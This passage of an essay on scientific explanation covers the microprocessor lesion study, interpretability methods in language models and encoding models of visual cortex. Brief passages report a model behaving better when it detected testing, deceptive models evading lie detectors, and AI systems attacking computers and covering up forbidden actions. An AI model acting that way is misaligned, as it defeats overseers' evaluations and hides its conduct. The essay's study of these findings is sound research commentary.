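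Chalmers seems right that he and Seth are trying to explain different things. Seth asks why someone has this experience rather than that one, or is conscious rather than unconscious, and researchers can look for the difference in the brain. Chalmers asks why a brain in a given state has any experience rather than none. To test an answer by intervention, we would have to keep the whole brain the same and remove only the experience, which nobody knows how to do. An explanation that shows what experience depends on, as Woodward's account requires, could therefore be complete without answering Chalmers's question.

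Even if people eventually lose interest in a question that no experiment bears on, as Seth could reply, that would not show that there was nothing left to explain. Under Watson's influence, many psychologists stopped asking about consciousness for decades without having explained it, and psychologists later returned to the question. The history of the study of life supports Seth only if explaining particular experiences also removes the reason for asking why there are any, and neither the complexity index nor the *Nature* experiment has done that yet.

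The real problem is still a reasonable choice for scientists, and Chalmers himself co-wrote the *Nature* paper. For the nine patients with high values, whether they are conscious is a more urgent question than why anyone is. Craver's argument that explanations show when a regularity will fail applies to these patients. Complexity goes with consciousness in people who can report their experiences, but without knowing why, doctors cannot be sure that it still does in a badly injured brain. Some unresponsive patients later recover enough to talk, and researchers can ask them what they remember, but a patient may well have been conscious and forgotten it.

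## A microprocessor and a language model examined part by part

Researchers can act on a conscious human brain only crudely, usually with a drug or a magnetic pulse that affects huge numbers of cells at once. If they could record every cell and switch off any they liked, we might expect them to be able to explain what the brain does. They can test that expectation on two kinds of machine in which they can inspect and change every part: an old computer chip, which engineers understand completely, and a language model, which nobody fully understands.

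### Three games on one chip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) treats the MOS 6502 chip as if it were an animal's nervous system. Versions of this chip ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had dissolved the casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. This let Jonas and Kording simulate the whole chip, record everything in it and alter anything they chose. The "behaviours" they studied were the opening seconds of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

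One forerunner of this idea is Brown's (2014) *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, in which an imaginary neuropsychologist tests a hundred computers damaged by hammers. The ones that don't display video properly all have damaged video cards, so she concludes that the card is necessary for display. She is right, but she still doesn't know how a computer works.

We know what a correct explanation of the 6502 looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the components the instruction calls for, such as registers, which each hold a small number, and a unit that does arithmetic. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of simple circuits called gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. An engineer can describe the chip at all three of Marr's levels. Jonas and Kording wanted to see how much of that description the usual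 methods of neuroscience would recover.

First they imitated brain damage by fixing one transistor at a time in its "on" position and checking whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two for 200, and stopped only one for 186. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Many lesion studies use reasoning that would class some of those 186 as "Donkey Kong transistors", responsible for that game in particular.

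No transistor in the chip is specialised for Donkey Kong. Suppose a fault stops an adder from carrying a 1 out of the lowest column. In binary, 2 + 1 is 10 + 01, which needs no carry, so the chip still gets 11, or 3. But 3 + 1 is 11 + 01, and without the carry the chip gets 10, or 2, instead of 100, or 4. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that has to add 3 and 1 before its first frame, it is the only one that fails to start, even though all three use the adder.

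The lesion explains why a damaged chip fails to start Donkey Kong when an intact one succeeds, which on Woodward's account is a shallow causal explanation. It doesn't show how the intact chip runs the game, and it gives little idea of what the same damage would do to a fourth game. No lesion could explain why the chip is running Donkey Kong rather than Pitfall, because that depends on which program someone has loaded.

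This is a reason to be cautious about the fear experiments in mice, because disabling a Donkey Kong transistor has as specific an effect as killing the CREB-rich cells did. But the mouse researchers had a reason to choose those cells beforehand, whereas Jonas and Kording tried every transistor.

The other methods also found real patterns in the chip that were easy to misread. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, though they are all physically the same type. The activity of a few transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel, as a visual neuron's might, but none of the five given as examples was directly involved in setting the brightness. Activity averaged over parts of the chip had rhythms that resembled brain waves but were by-products of the computation.

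Jonas and Kording also used Granger causality, which neuroscientists often use to infer influence between brain regions. The method counts X as a cause of Y if the past of X improves predictions of Y beyond what the past of Y already provides. A "cause" in this sense is only an aid to prediction, like the side effects of L-DOPA. The method correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic, but in the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

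Finally, Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns. One followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals matter, but the researchers recognised them by comparing the patterns with a list of 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and neuroscientists have no such list for the brain.

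### Whether the chip is a fair test

Brains differ from chips in several ways. Neurons are noisy, work in parallel and come in hundreds of types, and a brain can often reorganise itself after damage. Jonas and Kording agree that this is a reason to be careful about generalising, but point out that many of the differences ought to make the chip easier to understand. The chip is small, has one kind of transistor, and does exactly the same thing every time.

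The chip is harder to study in one respect, however, because its parts are much less specialised than those of a mammal's brain, as Jonas and Kording accept. A general-purpose chip like the 6502 uses the same adder for every program, so damage to one part is bound to be a poor guide to its function. Damage to a more specialised organ may be a better guide, but neuroscientists are still trying to find out how much better.

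Another objection is that good neuroscientists start from a hypothesis and design an experiment to test it. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they tested a naive use of these methods. They agree that someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. They also think the lesions would have been more informative if the program had been controlled, for example by making the chip do the same sum at every step. But they doubt that testing hypotheses is enough, because the number of possible models of the brain is enormous, and if the brain isn't simple, people may never guess the right one.

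I/O recordings, wiring diagrams and lesions are therefore not worthless, and the wiring diagram is what made the simulation possible.

The study is strong evidence against the idea that enough data and clever algorithms will produce an explanation on their own. It is a much weaker objection to work like that of Hodgkin and Huxley, who clamped the voltage to distinguish between possibilities they had already thought of.

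### Finding a fact in a language model

A language model is as open to inspection as the simulated chip. It consists of layers of simple units, also called neurons, and whoever runs it can read or change any activation and any weight (a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another). But training sets the weights automatically, so no engineer has a diagram of what they do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, describes what the field has yet to solve.

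An early project was to find where a model stores a fact. If a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", something in its weights must produce that answer. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for it using a method called causal tracing. They scrambled the model's representation of "Space Needle" so that it no longer answered correctly, then restored the original activations at one place at a time. Restoring them in certain middle layers often brought the correct answer back, so they edited the weights there to give the model a new "fact".

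In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing showed where to edit a fact. They edited facts at different layers and found that the tracing results were almost no help in choosing the best layer. They could often change a fact by editing a layer where tracing had given little sign of it. The Transmitter includes this possibility among its warnings to neuroscientists, who commonly infer what neurons do from the effects of stimulating or silencing them.

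This result is less surprising because researchers use tracing to find activations that are enough to restore the usual answer, and editing to find weights that can be changed to produce a different one. Similarly, a town's water may come from a single reservoir, but someone can dye it at any pipe along the way. Being able to control an answer by editing a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer normally supplies it.

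### Misleading interventions, and too many of them

The Transmitter also describes localisation illusions, in which an intervention wrongly ties part of a network to a function. A toy network with three units shows how this can happen. For an input x, let

a = x, b = 0, c = x, and output = 2b + c.

Only unit c produces the output. Unit a carries the input but affects nothing else, and unit b could affect the output but is never active.

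Suppose that an experimenter thinks the network stores its input in the combination a + b. She runs it on x = 1, then replaces a + b with the value it would have for x = −1, and leaves a − b alone. Now a + b = −1 and a − b = 1, so a = 0 and b = −1. The output is 2(−1) + 1 = −1, exactly what the network gives for x = −1. She seems to have found where it stores the input, yet she never touched c. Her intervention turned on a unit that does nothing in normal use. Setting a and b to zero would have exposed the mistake, since the output would have stayed the same. (Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda published a fuller version of this example in 2023.)

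More tests can catch such errors, but there are too many to run them all. Switching off one part at a time misses cases where either of two parts can do a job, because losing one changes nothing. Jonas and Kording needed 3,510 lesions per game to test each transistor on its own. Testing every pair would take about 6.2 million tests per game, which is conceivable, but testing every combination would take 2³⁵¹⁰, a number with more than a thousand digits.

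In the worst case, the number of interventions needed to fully understand a network's circuits grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and even an approximate understanding can be out of reach. The Transmitter calls these limits complexity barriers. A real network may be much more orderly than the worst case. For instance, researchers did not have to try every combination of one language model's parts to trace how it adds two numbers. But finding a circuit this way does not guarantee that the rest of the network is irrelevant.

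### Features that steer and features that don't

For years, single neurons looked like the wrong parts to study, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2023, studying combinations of neurons raised hopes. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simplified example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Researchers trained a second, smaller network to find such combinations, known as features. By 2024 and 2025, much of the excitement had faded. Different teams got different features from the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

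To see whether a feature matters, researchers steer with it. If h is the model's activation and v is the pattern for the feature, they replace h with

h + αv,

where a positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), published in May, shows why this test is needed. When researchers asked a model for the colour of grass in one word, two features for "green" were active. They responded to similar texts and favoured similar words, but suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing.

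The researchers then looked at which later features each one influenced. The feature that had no effect on the answer was connected to features for writing colours as computer codes. They reasoned that this feature should matter if the question called for a code, so they asked for the hexadecimal value of green. This time, suppressing the feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). They had used their explanation of the feature to predict the result of an intervention they had not yet tried, which is better evidence for the explanation than any number of texts on which the feature is active.

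It is harder to do this for features in general. The researchers gathered ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank each group by how likely each feature was to be the one that worked. They scored the ranking as

(rank of the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1),

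so a perfect score is 0 and guessing averages 0.5. With examples of the texts that most activated each feature, the score was 0.457, which is barely better than guessing. Adding each feature's later connections brought it to 0.381, and also adding the words it directly favoured brought it to 0.355. Connections help, but the quickest way to find out whether a feature steers a model is still to try it.

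Steering can also work when researchers know very little about the mechanism. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model no longer misbehaved on the existing tests, but it had also become much better at detecting that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern for this awareness by comparing the model's activations on a pair of prompts. When they subtracted the pattern, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses the case to argue that partial understanding can be enough for useful control.

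Subtracting the pattern was useful because it showed that the zero could not be trusted. But treating the 8 per cent as how often the model misbehaves when it doesn't detect a test requires a causal claim, that the subtraction removed the awareness and did not cause misbehaviour in some other way. Google DeepMind acknowledges that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty. The same problem arises when a doctor lowers a dose of L-DOPA and changes more than the involuntary movements. Researchers can steer a model without knowing the whole mechanism, but they need to know something about what they changed to interpret the result.

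### How much understanding to aim for

Google DeepMind's team, led by Neel Nanda, used this case to justify a change of direction. In December 2025 it announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would focus on problems where it could measure success. It called these proxy tasks because they stand in for the larger problem of making future AI systems safe. One example is finding a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model.

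The team argued mainly from its own experience. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a kind of network for extracting features, and had judged them by how accurately a few features could reconstruct the original activations. The scores improved, but the team couldn't tell what that meant. The features were disappointing on practical tasks. For instance, the team had expected classifiers built from them to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The features were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. The team also listed obstacles to full reverse engineering, including self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when a researcher disables one.

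This resembles Watson's programme, with prediction and control as the test of success, except that the researchers look inside the system. The approach still leaves room for explanation. Google DeepMind suggests that someone with a hypothesis about a mechanism can make it their task to predict, from that hypothesis, what an intervention will do. The danger is choosing a task that is too easy. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test, then miss a model that deceives people without writing anything like that.

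Defenders of the ambitious goal have to say what reaching it would involve, since no person could keep billions of weights in mind. They might settle for being able to answer any particular question about a model, given enough time. But to be certain of an answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network would make it wrong, which again requires knowledge of the whole. If they accept well-supported answers instead, as other scientists do, they differ from the pragmatists mainly in how long they will work before expecting a practical result. Working longer can still be sensible, because a general method might work on future models when today's shortcuts fail.

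The ambitious side gained new evidence in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on single neurons too early. The most famous example against them was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who works at the company Goodfire and had helped to spread the old view, now thinks that this neuron detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it also responds to pool tables but not to a snail's shell. In 2023, Cammarata interpreted 1.7 per cent of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. Using newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

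Cammarata's estimate for a larger model, Qwen3-32B, is about 90 per cent. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and the blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a like-for-like comparison. The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as one meaning. One neuron among Cammarata's examples responds to "iy", to "diy" and to "do it yourself", which he regards as a single job with offshoots. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Nanda thinks this definition is too loose and that several of the examples still mix unrelated meanings.

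Chomsky made a similar complaint about Skinner, who could name the property that controlled a remark only after hearing it. Anyone who has seen the pictures can find something that cats and cars have in common. The remedy is to write down the description first and see whether it predicts new responses. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, applied this test to neurons in language models and concluded that their activity is largely predictable from short descriptions.

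Even perfect descriptions of single neurons would leave much unexplained. Engineers know what each transistor in the 6502 does, but they understand the chip because they also know how transistors make gates and gates make adders. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Cammarata expects such combinations to become easier to work out as researchers explain more of the network, since explaining one part limits what the neighbouring parts can be doing. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and describes as highly speculative the further idea that this may be most of what we need.

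The number of neurons involved also matters. Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer that a model was using, and its prediction error rose by just 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. So larger models may have neurons that are easier to describe, while each prediction depends on far more of them. An average error can also hide a rare behaviour, which may be the one researchers most want to explain.

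Anthropic's interpretability team, long the best-known advocate of full understanding, has moved towards the pragmatic side. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Another is the need to find out why Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

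The team is still seeking an explanation, because investigators of such an incident want to know what in the situation led the model to act as it did. A full map of the network might help, but they could answer the question without one by showing what change to the situation, or to the model's internal state, would have made it act differently.

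## Predicting and driving neurons in the visual cortex

Some artificial networks are very hard to explain but are the best available predictors of neural activity in the visual cortex. Neuroscientists use networks that recognise objects to calculate how a monkey's neurons will respond to a picture. They have also begun to design pictures that push chosen neurons to unusual levels of activity. They disagree about whether either achievement explains how vision works.

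### From an image classifier to an encoding model

The neurons discussed here belong to the ventral visual pathway, a chain of brain areas that helps us recognise what we see. Signals from the eye reach area V1, then pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT. Many V1 neurons respond best to an edge at a particular angle, while IT neurons respond to more complicated things, such as faces. An encoding model predicts a neuron's response from the picture in front of the animal. A short formula does this fairly well for V1, because each neuron roughly adds up the light in some places, subtracts the light in others, and fires if the result is high enough. Short formulas have worked much less well for V4 and IT.

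A deep network has many layers of units, each of which does similar arithmetic. If a unit's inputs are n₁, n₂ and so on, its output is

N(a₁n₁ + a₂n₂ + ... + b),

where the a's are weights, b is a constant and N is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, point out that physiologists already describe visual neurons in this way. If the description is too crude, it is too crude for a good deal of experimental work as well.

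Training adjusts the weights until the network can sort photographs into, typically, 1,000 categories. At this stage the network has received no data from any brain. To turn it into an encoding model, researchers show the same photographs to a monkey and to the network, and record the neuron's responses and the activations f₁, f₂ and so on in one layer. They then look for the weights that make

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + ... + c

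as close as possible to what the neuron did, and test the result on photographs they held back. Layers near the top of such networks turned out to predict IT neurons well, and middle layers V4 neurons. Early layers even predicted V1 better than the short formula did.

In a companion paper, Cao and Yamins call this surprising, because the networks learned only to classify. They compare the networks with a model that is given the category of every object. That model classifies perfectly but predicts IT neurons less well than the networks do, so the fact that IT neurons signal what kind of object is present does not fully explain the networks' success.

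The fitted weights are easy to over-interpret. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models*, warn that when two features often occur together, a large weight on one does not show that the neuron uses it. They add that good predictions from a single model constrain theory little, and recommend comparing many models.

### Pictures that drive chosen neurons

In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) chose a target response and used an encoding model in reverse to find a picture that should produce it. This is close to Watson's hope of working out the stimulus from the response. They recorded from V4 in monkeys and matched the model to between 5 and 40 neural sites at a time. (A site is the spot an electrode records from, and may include several neurons.) A program then altered a picture's pixels step by step,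 each time in the direction that the model predicted would bring the response closer to the target.

The first goal was to drive one site as hard as possible. The resulting pictures did not look like natural objects, but according to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* they produced about 40 per cent more activity, on average, than natural images did. The second and harder goal was to drive one site while keeping its neighbours quiet. This worked for most of the sites tested, including some that respond to overlapping parts of the scene.

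Bashivan and colleagues regard control as a test of the knowledge in a model. Researchers usually test encoding models on photographs much like those used to fit them, so a model can score well and still fail on other kinds of image. Synthetic images test for this. The model's accuracy fell from nearly 90 per cent on natural images to about 54 per cent on synthetic ones, but it was still accurate enough to be useful. DiCarlo told MIT News that the model is useful whether or not anyone understands it, and that he preferred showing this to debating understanding "in an academic sense".

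The same laboratory has since obtained strong effects from pictures that look almost unchanged. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded from IT in three monkeys. On the first day they fitted the model to typically ten sites, and overnight they computed small changes to a new set of photographs. On the second day they showed the monkeys both versions. For one site, ordinary photographs produced between 54 and 294 spikes a second, while the altered ones averaged 514. Across more general tests, the intended change was typically 2.7 standard deviations of the sites' normal activity, about two and a half times as large as the unintended change. They also produced a pattern of changes across the sites that spelled "MIT", one column of the letters at a time.

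The model overestimated the strength of these effects, but it was mostly right about which combinations of sites would be easiest to move. It also predicted that no single pattern of pixels would work when added to every photograph, so the researchers computed a separate change for each one.

In all these experiments the researchers intervened on the picture, not on the brain. The results show what a neuron's activity depends on in the outside world, which on Woodward's account counts as an explanation, though a shallow one. They don't show that the steps inside the network resemble those between the eye and IT, because a very different program that computed the same responses would have produced the same pictures.

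### Equal prediction, unequal control

Hundreds of networks now predict neural responses in IT and nearby areas about equally well. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, tested whether two of them would also control neurons equally well. Both were ResNet-50 networks, but one had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training, in which the network must give the right answer despite small pixel changes designed to mislead it.

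They fitted both networks to IT sites in a monkey using 800 natural photographs, and for many sites the two networks predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well. They picked the five most reliable sites. For each site and each network, they took ten photographs and made eleven versions of each, with the network's predicted responses evenly spaced from low to high. They showed these versions to the monkey the next day.

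| | Adversarially trained | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 | 0.470 |
| Second monkey | 0.711 | 0.308 |

The numbers are average correlations between the planned and measured responses, where 1 means perfect agreement. Squaring them gives the share of variation that the planned level accounted for, which in the first monkey was roughly 73 per cent with one network and 22 per cent with the other. Prince and colleagues also made pictures for which one network predicted strong firing and the other suppression. Only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' measured responses.

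The pictures suggest why. To raise a site's response, the adversarially trained network strengthened the contours of faces, while the other network mostly altered textures such as hair and fur. Faces, hair and fur often appear together in natural photographs, so a model can use any of them to predict the activity of a neuron that responds to only one of them.

Five sites per monkey is a small sample, but the result has held up in a larger one. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a version of the experiment with five monkeys, ten networks and three regions of the visual cortex. All the networks except AlexNet, an older one, predicted neurons' responses to natural images about equally well. The adversarially trained networks controlled neurons best, whether their architecture was a ResNet or a vision transformer.

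Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, trace the problem to how researchers fit the weights. Here is an invented example with only two features. Let s measure the coarse shapes in a picture and t the fine texture, and suppose that a neuron responds only to shape:

response = 3s + noise.

Across natural photographs, s has a standard deviation of 10 and t has a standard deviation of only 0.5. The noise has a standard deviation of 40. Model A has the correct weights and predicts 3s. Model B has a mistaken weight for texture and predicts 3s + 4t.

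On natural photographs, the mistake barely affects the accuracy of the predictions. The variance of the responses is 3² × 10² + 40² = 2,500, of which model A accounts for 900, or 36 per cent. Model B's extra term adds 4² × 0.5² = 4 to the error, so it accounts for 35.8 per cent. A mistake of this size is also easy to make. With 400 photographs, the standard error of a weight is the noise's standard deviation divided by the product of √400 and the feature's standard deviation. This gives 40/(20 × 10) = 0.2 for shape but 40/(20 × 0.5) = 4 for texture, which is as large as the mistake in model B's texture weight.

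Suppose we use each model to change a picture by a total distance of 5, in the direction it predicts will raise the response most. With Model A, we put the whole change into shape. The model predicts a rise of 3 × 5 = 15, and the neuron's average response rises by 15. With Model B, we divide the change in proportion to the model's weights, adding 3 to s and 4 to t, for a total distance of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The model predicts a rise of 9 + 16 = 25, but the neuron doesn't respond to texture, so the actual rise is 9. The new picture's texture is also eight standard deviations from normal, which is why such pictures look unnatural.

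The example also reproduces an odder finding by Wang and colleagues, that some networks whose own pictures fail to drive neurons can still predict which pictures made by other networks will work. Model B correctly predicts a rise of 15 when we give it model A's picture, in which only s has changed.

Real experiments use thousands of features and usually penalise large weights, which would shrink model B's mistake but might not remove it. Wang and colleagues worked out their theory after seeing the results it explains, but it also makes further predictions about how the number of photographs, the number of features and the noise determine when control will fail. Testing those predictions could provide evidence against the theory.

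L-DOPA's side effects posed the same problem. Testing predictions on natural photographs could not distinguish the two networks, but intervention could, so Bashivan and colleagues were right to treat control as the stricter test.

### Whether accurate models cost us understanding

Mazviita Chirimuuta's argument about normalisation concerned simple formulas for neurons. In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, Chirimuuta (2020) argues that the networks that have replaced such formulas, and now predict neurons best, give scientists less understanding than the formulas did.

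She takes her standard from the philosopher Henk de Regt. He counts a theory as intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. De Regt and Dennis Dieks imagined an oracle that always gives correct predictions but never shows how it reached them. They deny that the oracle would be a scientific theory.

The criterion is easiest to apply to one of Chirimuuta's own cases, devices that move a cursor or robotic arm using signals from the motor cortex. An early method assumes that each neuron fires most for movement in one preferred direction. Each neuron is represented by an arrow in that direction, with a length proportional to its firing rate, and the arrows are added together. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires 30 times a second and one that prefers "left" fires 10 times, the total points down and about 18 degrees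 to the left. Anyone can see roughly where it will point without calculating the angle, and that more firing from the second neuron would turn it further left. Engineers can now train a network to do the job, and in one comparison users reached their targets faster with it. But its builders cannot say in advance how a change in a given neuron's firing will affect the network's output.

The first models of vision added and subtracted light, and the second generation included effects between neurons, such as normalisation. Both predicted responses to simple laboratory patterns but did poorly on natural scenes. Neural networks do much better. In 2016 Lane McIntosh and colleagues trained one on the responses of retinal cells to random flicker, and it then predicted responses to films of natural scenes fairly well.

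Chirimuuta thinks networks predict better than the older models for the same reason that they are harder to understand. She finds the older models intelligible because scientists can draw them as circuits, they start from explicit assumptions about what neurons compute, they are basically linear, and their builders can write down the function that turns input into output. A network predicts better because it approximates a function too complicated to describe in these ways. She thinks better tools for inspecting networks would not remove the difficulty, since the full equation would still have far too many terms for anyone to foresee its behaviour by looking at it.

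She also objects to Bashivan and colleagues' suggestion that neuroscientists could define understanding as the ability to predict and control. De Regt's oracle might design perfect pictures for driving neurons, but its users still couldn't say why a neuron computes one function rather than another. This seems right, but control can still show something about understanding, since the network that drove neurons better also gave a better idea of what they respond to.

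Chirimuuta's further conclusion, that understanding does not require true or even approximately true explanations, is more doubtful. She bases it on the fact that the simple models help scientists despite being false in many conditions. But a scientist who can foresee what a model implies has so far understood only the model. If the neuron then does something else, as V1 neurons do when the older models are applied to natural scenes, the scientist has not understood the neuron. Chirimuuta can reply that a false model may be true enough for some purposes. That is so, but then the understanding seems to come from the part that is true enough.

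*Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, a 2026 essay in The Transmitter, also raises her worry, but describes what is missing as compression, which means reducing many observations to a description short enough to hold in one's head. Its main evidence is an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a network on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. The network predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but when the researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its outputs made no sense and implied different laws of gravity for different sets of data.

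The essay compares such networks to Ptolemy's epicycles, and its example of what an explanation should look like is the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which Craver had likened to epicycles. So a model can be compressed without being mechanistic, and the essay's standard for explanation differs from Craver's. The essay also defends understanding partly by its results, arguing that nobody could send a rocket to the moon with Vafa's network. The experiments on V4 and IT complicate this defence, because researchers controlled neurons there with networks that nobody could compress.

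Recent work has started to compress these networks. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) first built a large network that predicted V4 neurons very well, then looked for much smaller ones that could do the same. They report that models of V1 and IT could also be strongly compressed. One small network imitated a neuron that responds to dots, and the researchers understood its workings well enough to propose a circuit that experimenters can look for in the brain. The ability to suggest such a circuit is one of the virtues that Chirimuuta found in the older models but not in networks.

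Others have built models out of readable steps from the start. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) compares one such model with seven earlier interpretable models and with AlexNet, using brain scans of people looking at photographs. In early visual areas, the new model scored 0.443, against 0.400 for the best earlier interpretable model, and matched AlexNet. In ventral areas, it scored 0.317, against 0.256 for the best earlier interpretable model and 0.391 for AlexNet. AlexNet was the weakest predictor of the ten networks in Wang's study of monkeys, so the gap between readable models and the best networks is probably wider than this.

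At least for early visual areas, these results count against Chirimuuta's stronger claim that a model can be very intelligible or accurate but not both. They are consistent with a weaker version, because a compact network is still harder to follow than a sum of light and dark patches, and in the ventral areas scientists still give up some accuracy for a model they can understand.

### Whether a network can be a mechanistic explanation

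Cao and Yamins argue that networks of this kind explain as well as predict. An image classifier seems to fail Kaplan and Craver's requirement that a model's variables correspond to parts of the mechanism, because no unit in it corresponds to a particular neuron. But no neuron in one monkey's IT corresponds to a particular neuron in another monkey's either, and researchers still say that the two animals see by the same mechanism. Cao and Yamins's revised requirement, 3M++, takes this into account.

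Cao and Yamins judge mechanistic models by two conditions. The first is that the model must be runnable, meaning it must itself produce the phenomenon from the input that the real system gets. A model that recognises a dog from pixels meets this condition, while one that is given the label "dog" does not. Running the model checks that its builders have not left out something essential. The second condition is that researchers relate the model to a brain as they relate one brain to another. If a weighted combination of neurons in one monkey is an acceptable match for a neuron in a second monkey, a weighted combination of units in a network should be acceptable too. Cao and Yamins conclude that, by these standards, some networks are reasonably good mechanistic models of the ventral pathway at an abstract level.

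Cao and Yamins concede to critics like Chirimuuta that nobody can predict what a deep network will do by looking at a formula, but add that there was never much reason to expect such a formula for the brain. Chirimuuta thinks networks leave open why neurons compute one function and not another, and Cao and Yamins offer an answer. They argue that if a task is so hard that it has few solutions, the systems that perform it must resemble each other in important ways, whether evolution or an engineer produced them. Bruno Olshausen and David Field gave an early example when they trained a simple network to transmit images accurately with as little activity as possible. It developed edge detectors much like those in V1, although nobody had built them in.

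This is a real explanation if the task has few solutions, but the experiments by Prince and colleagues suggest that classifying photographs has too many. Their two networks had the same architecture and learned the same categories, yet one relied on contours and the other on fur. Adversarial training brought the features closer to the monkey's. According to Wang, it did so in two different architectures, so the demands of the task may matter more than the design of the network. That supports the idea of explaining neurons by the demands on them, but those demands must include more than naming objects. An animal plausibly also needs to recognise things when small details change.

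The second condition of 3M++ also looks too easy to satisfy. With thousands of units to combine, researchers can fit a neuron's responses in many ways. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) notes that even two models with identical predictions for every image may encode the information in different forms. Limiting the number of units used to predict each neuron generally made trained networks stand out more clearly from networks with random weights. A good fit is weak evidence for a shared mechanism if the method of comparison blurs the difference between a trained network and a random one. Cao and Yamins could accept a stricter comparison without giving up their approach, since they already treat their abstractions as provisional. But they would have to apply it between monkeys as well, and the monkeys might turn out less alike than expected.

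Critics have also attacked the claim that such networks see as we do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2022 that the networks don't match the visual system in detail, citing their bias towards texture. For example, many networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, while people see a cat. Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love questioned whether the networks' layers correspond to visual areas in the brain. They fed recorded brain activity into a network to test whether it could still categorise the picture. Even activity from early visual areas worked only when they fed it into a late layer. If early layers performed the same function as early visual areas, the activity should have worked there too.

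Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues (2025), in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, think that objections like these count against particular claims about particular deep neural networks (DNNs), not against such networks as explanations in general. Craver, one of the co-authors, has written a lot about models that predict without explaining. They recommend saying what one means by explanation, which phenomenon needs explaining, and which features of the model are supposed to be present in the brain. For example, nobody thinks that a layer has as many units as an area has neurons, so a mismatch in those numbers is harmless, whereas Sexton and Love's result matters to anyone who claims that layers correspond to areas. Colaço and colleagues also separate two complaints about intelligibility. We may not understand how the network works, or we may not understand how its activations relate to a neuron's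 firing, and progress on one need not help with the other.

Their advice makes the dispute more manageable. If the explanandum is why an IT site fires more for one picture than for another, a network that can drive the site explains something, because it shows which features of the picture make the difference. If it is how the cortex gets from the picture to the response, the intermediate steps must also be tested. An experimenter could silence some of the neurons in V4, switch off the matching units in the network, and see whether IT and the network's later layers change in the same way.

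## Centaur, a model that predicts human choices

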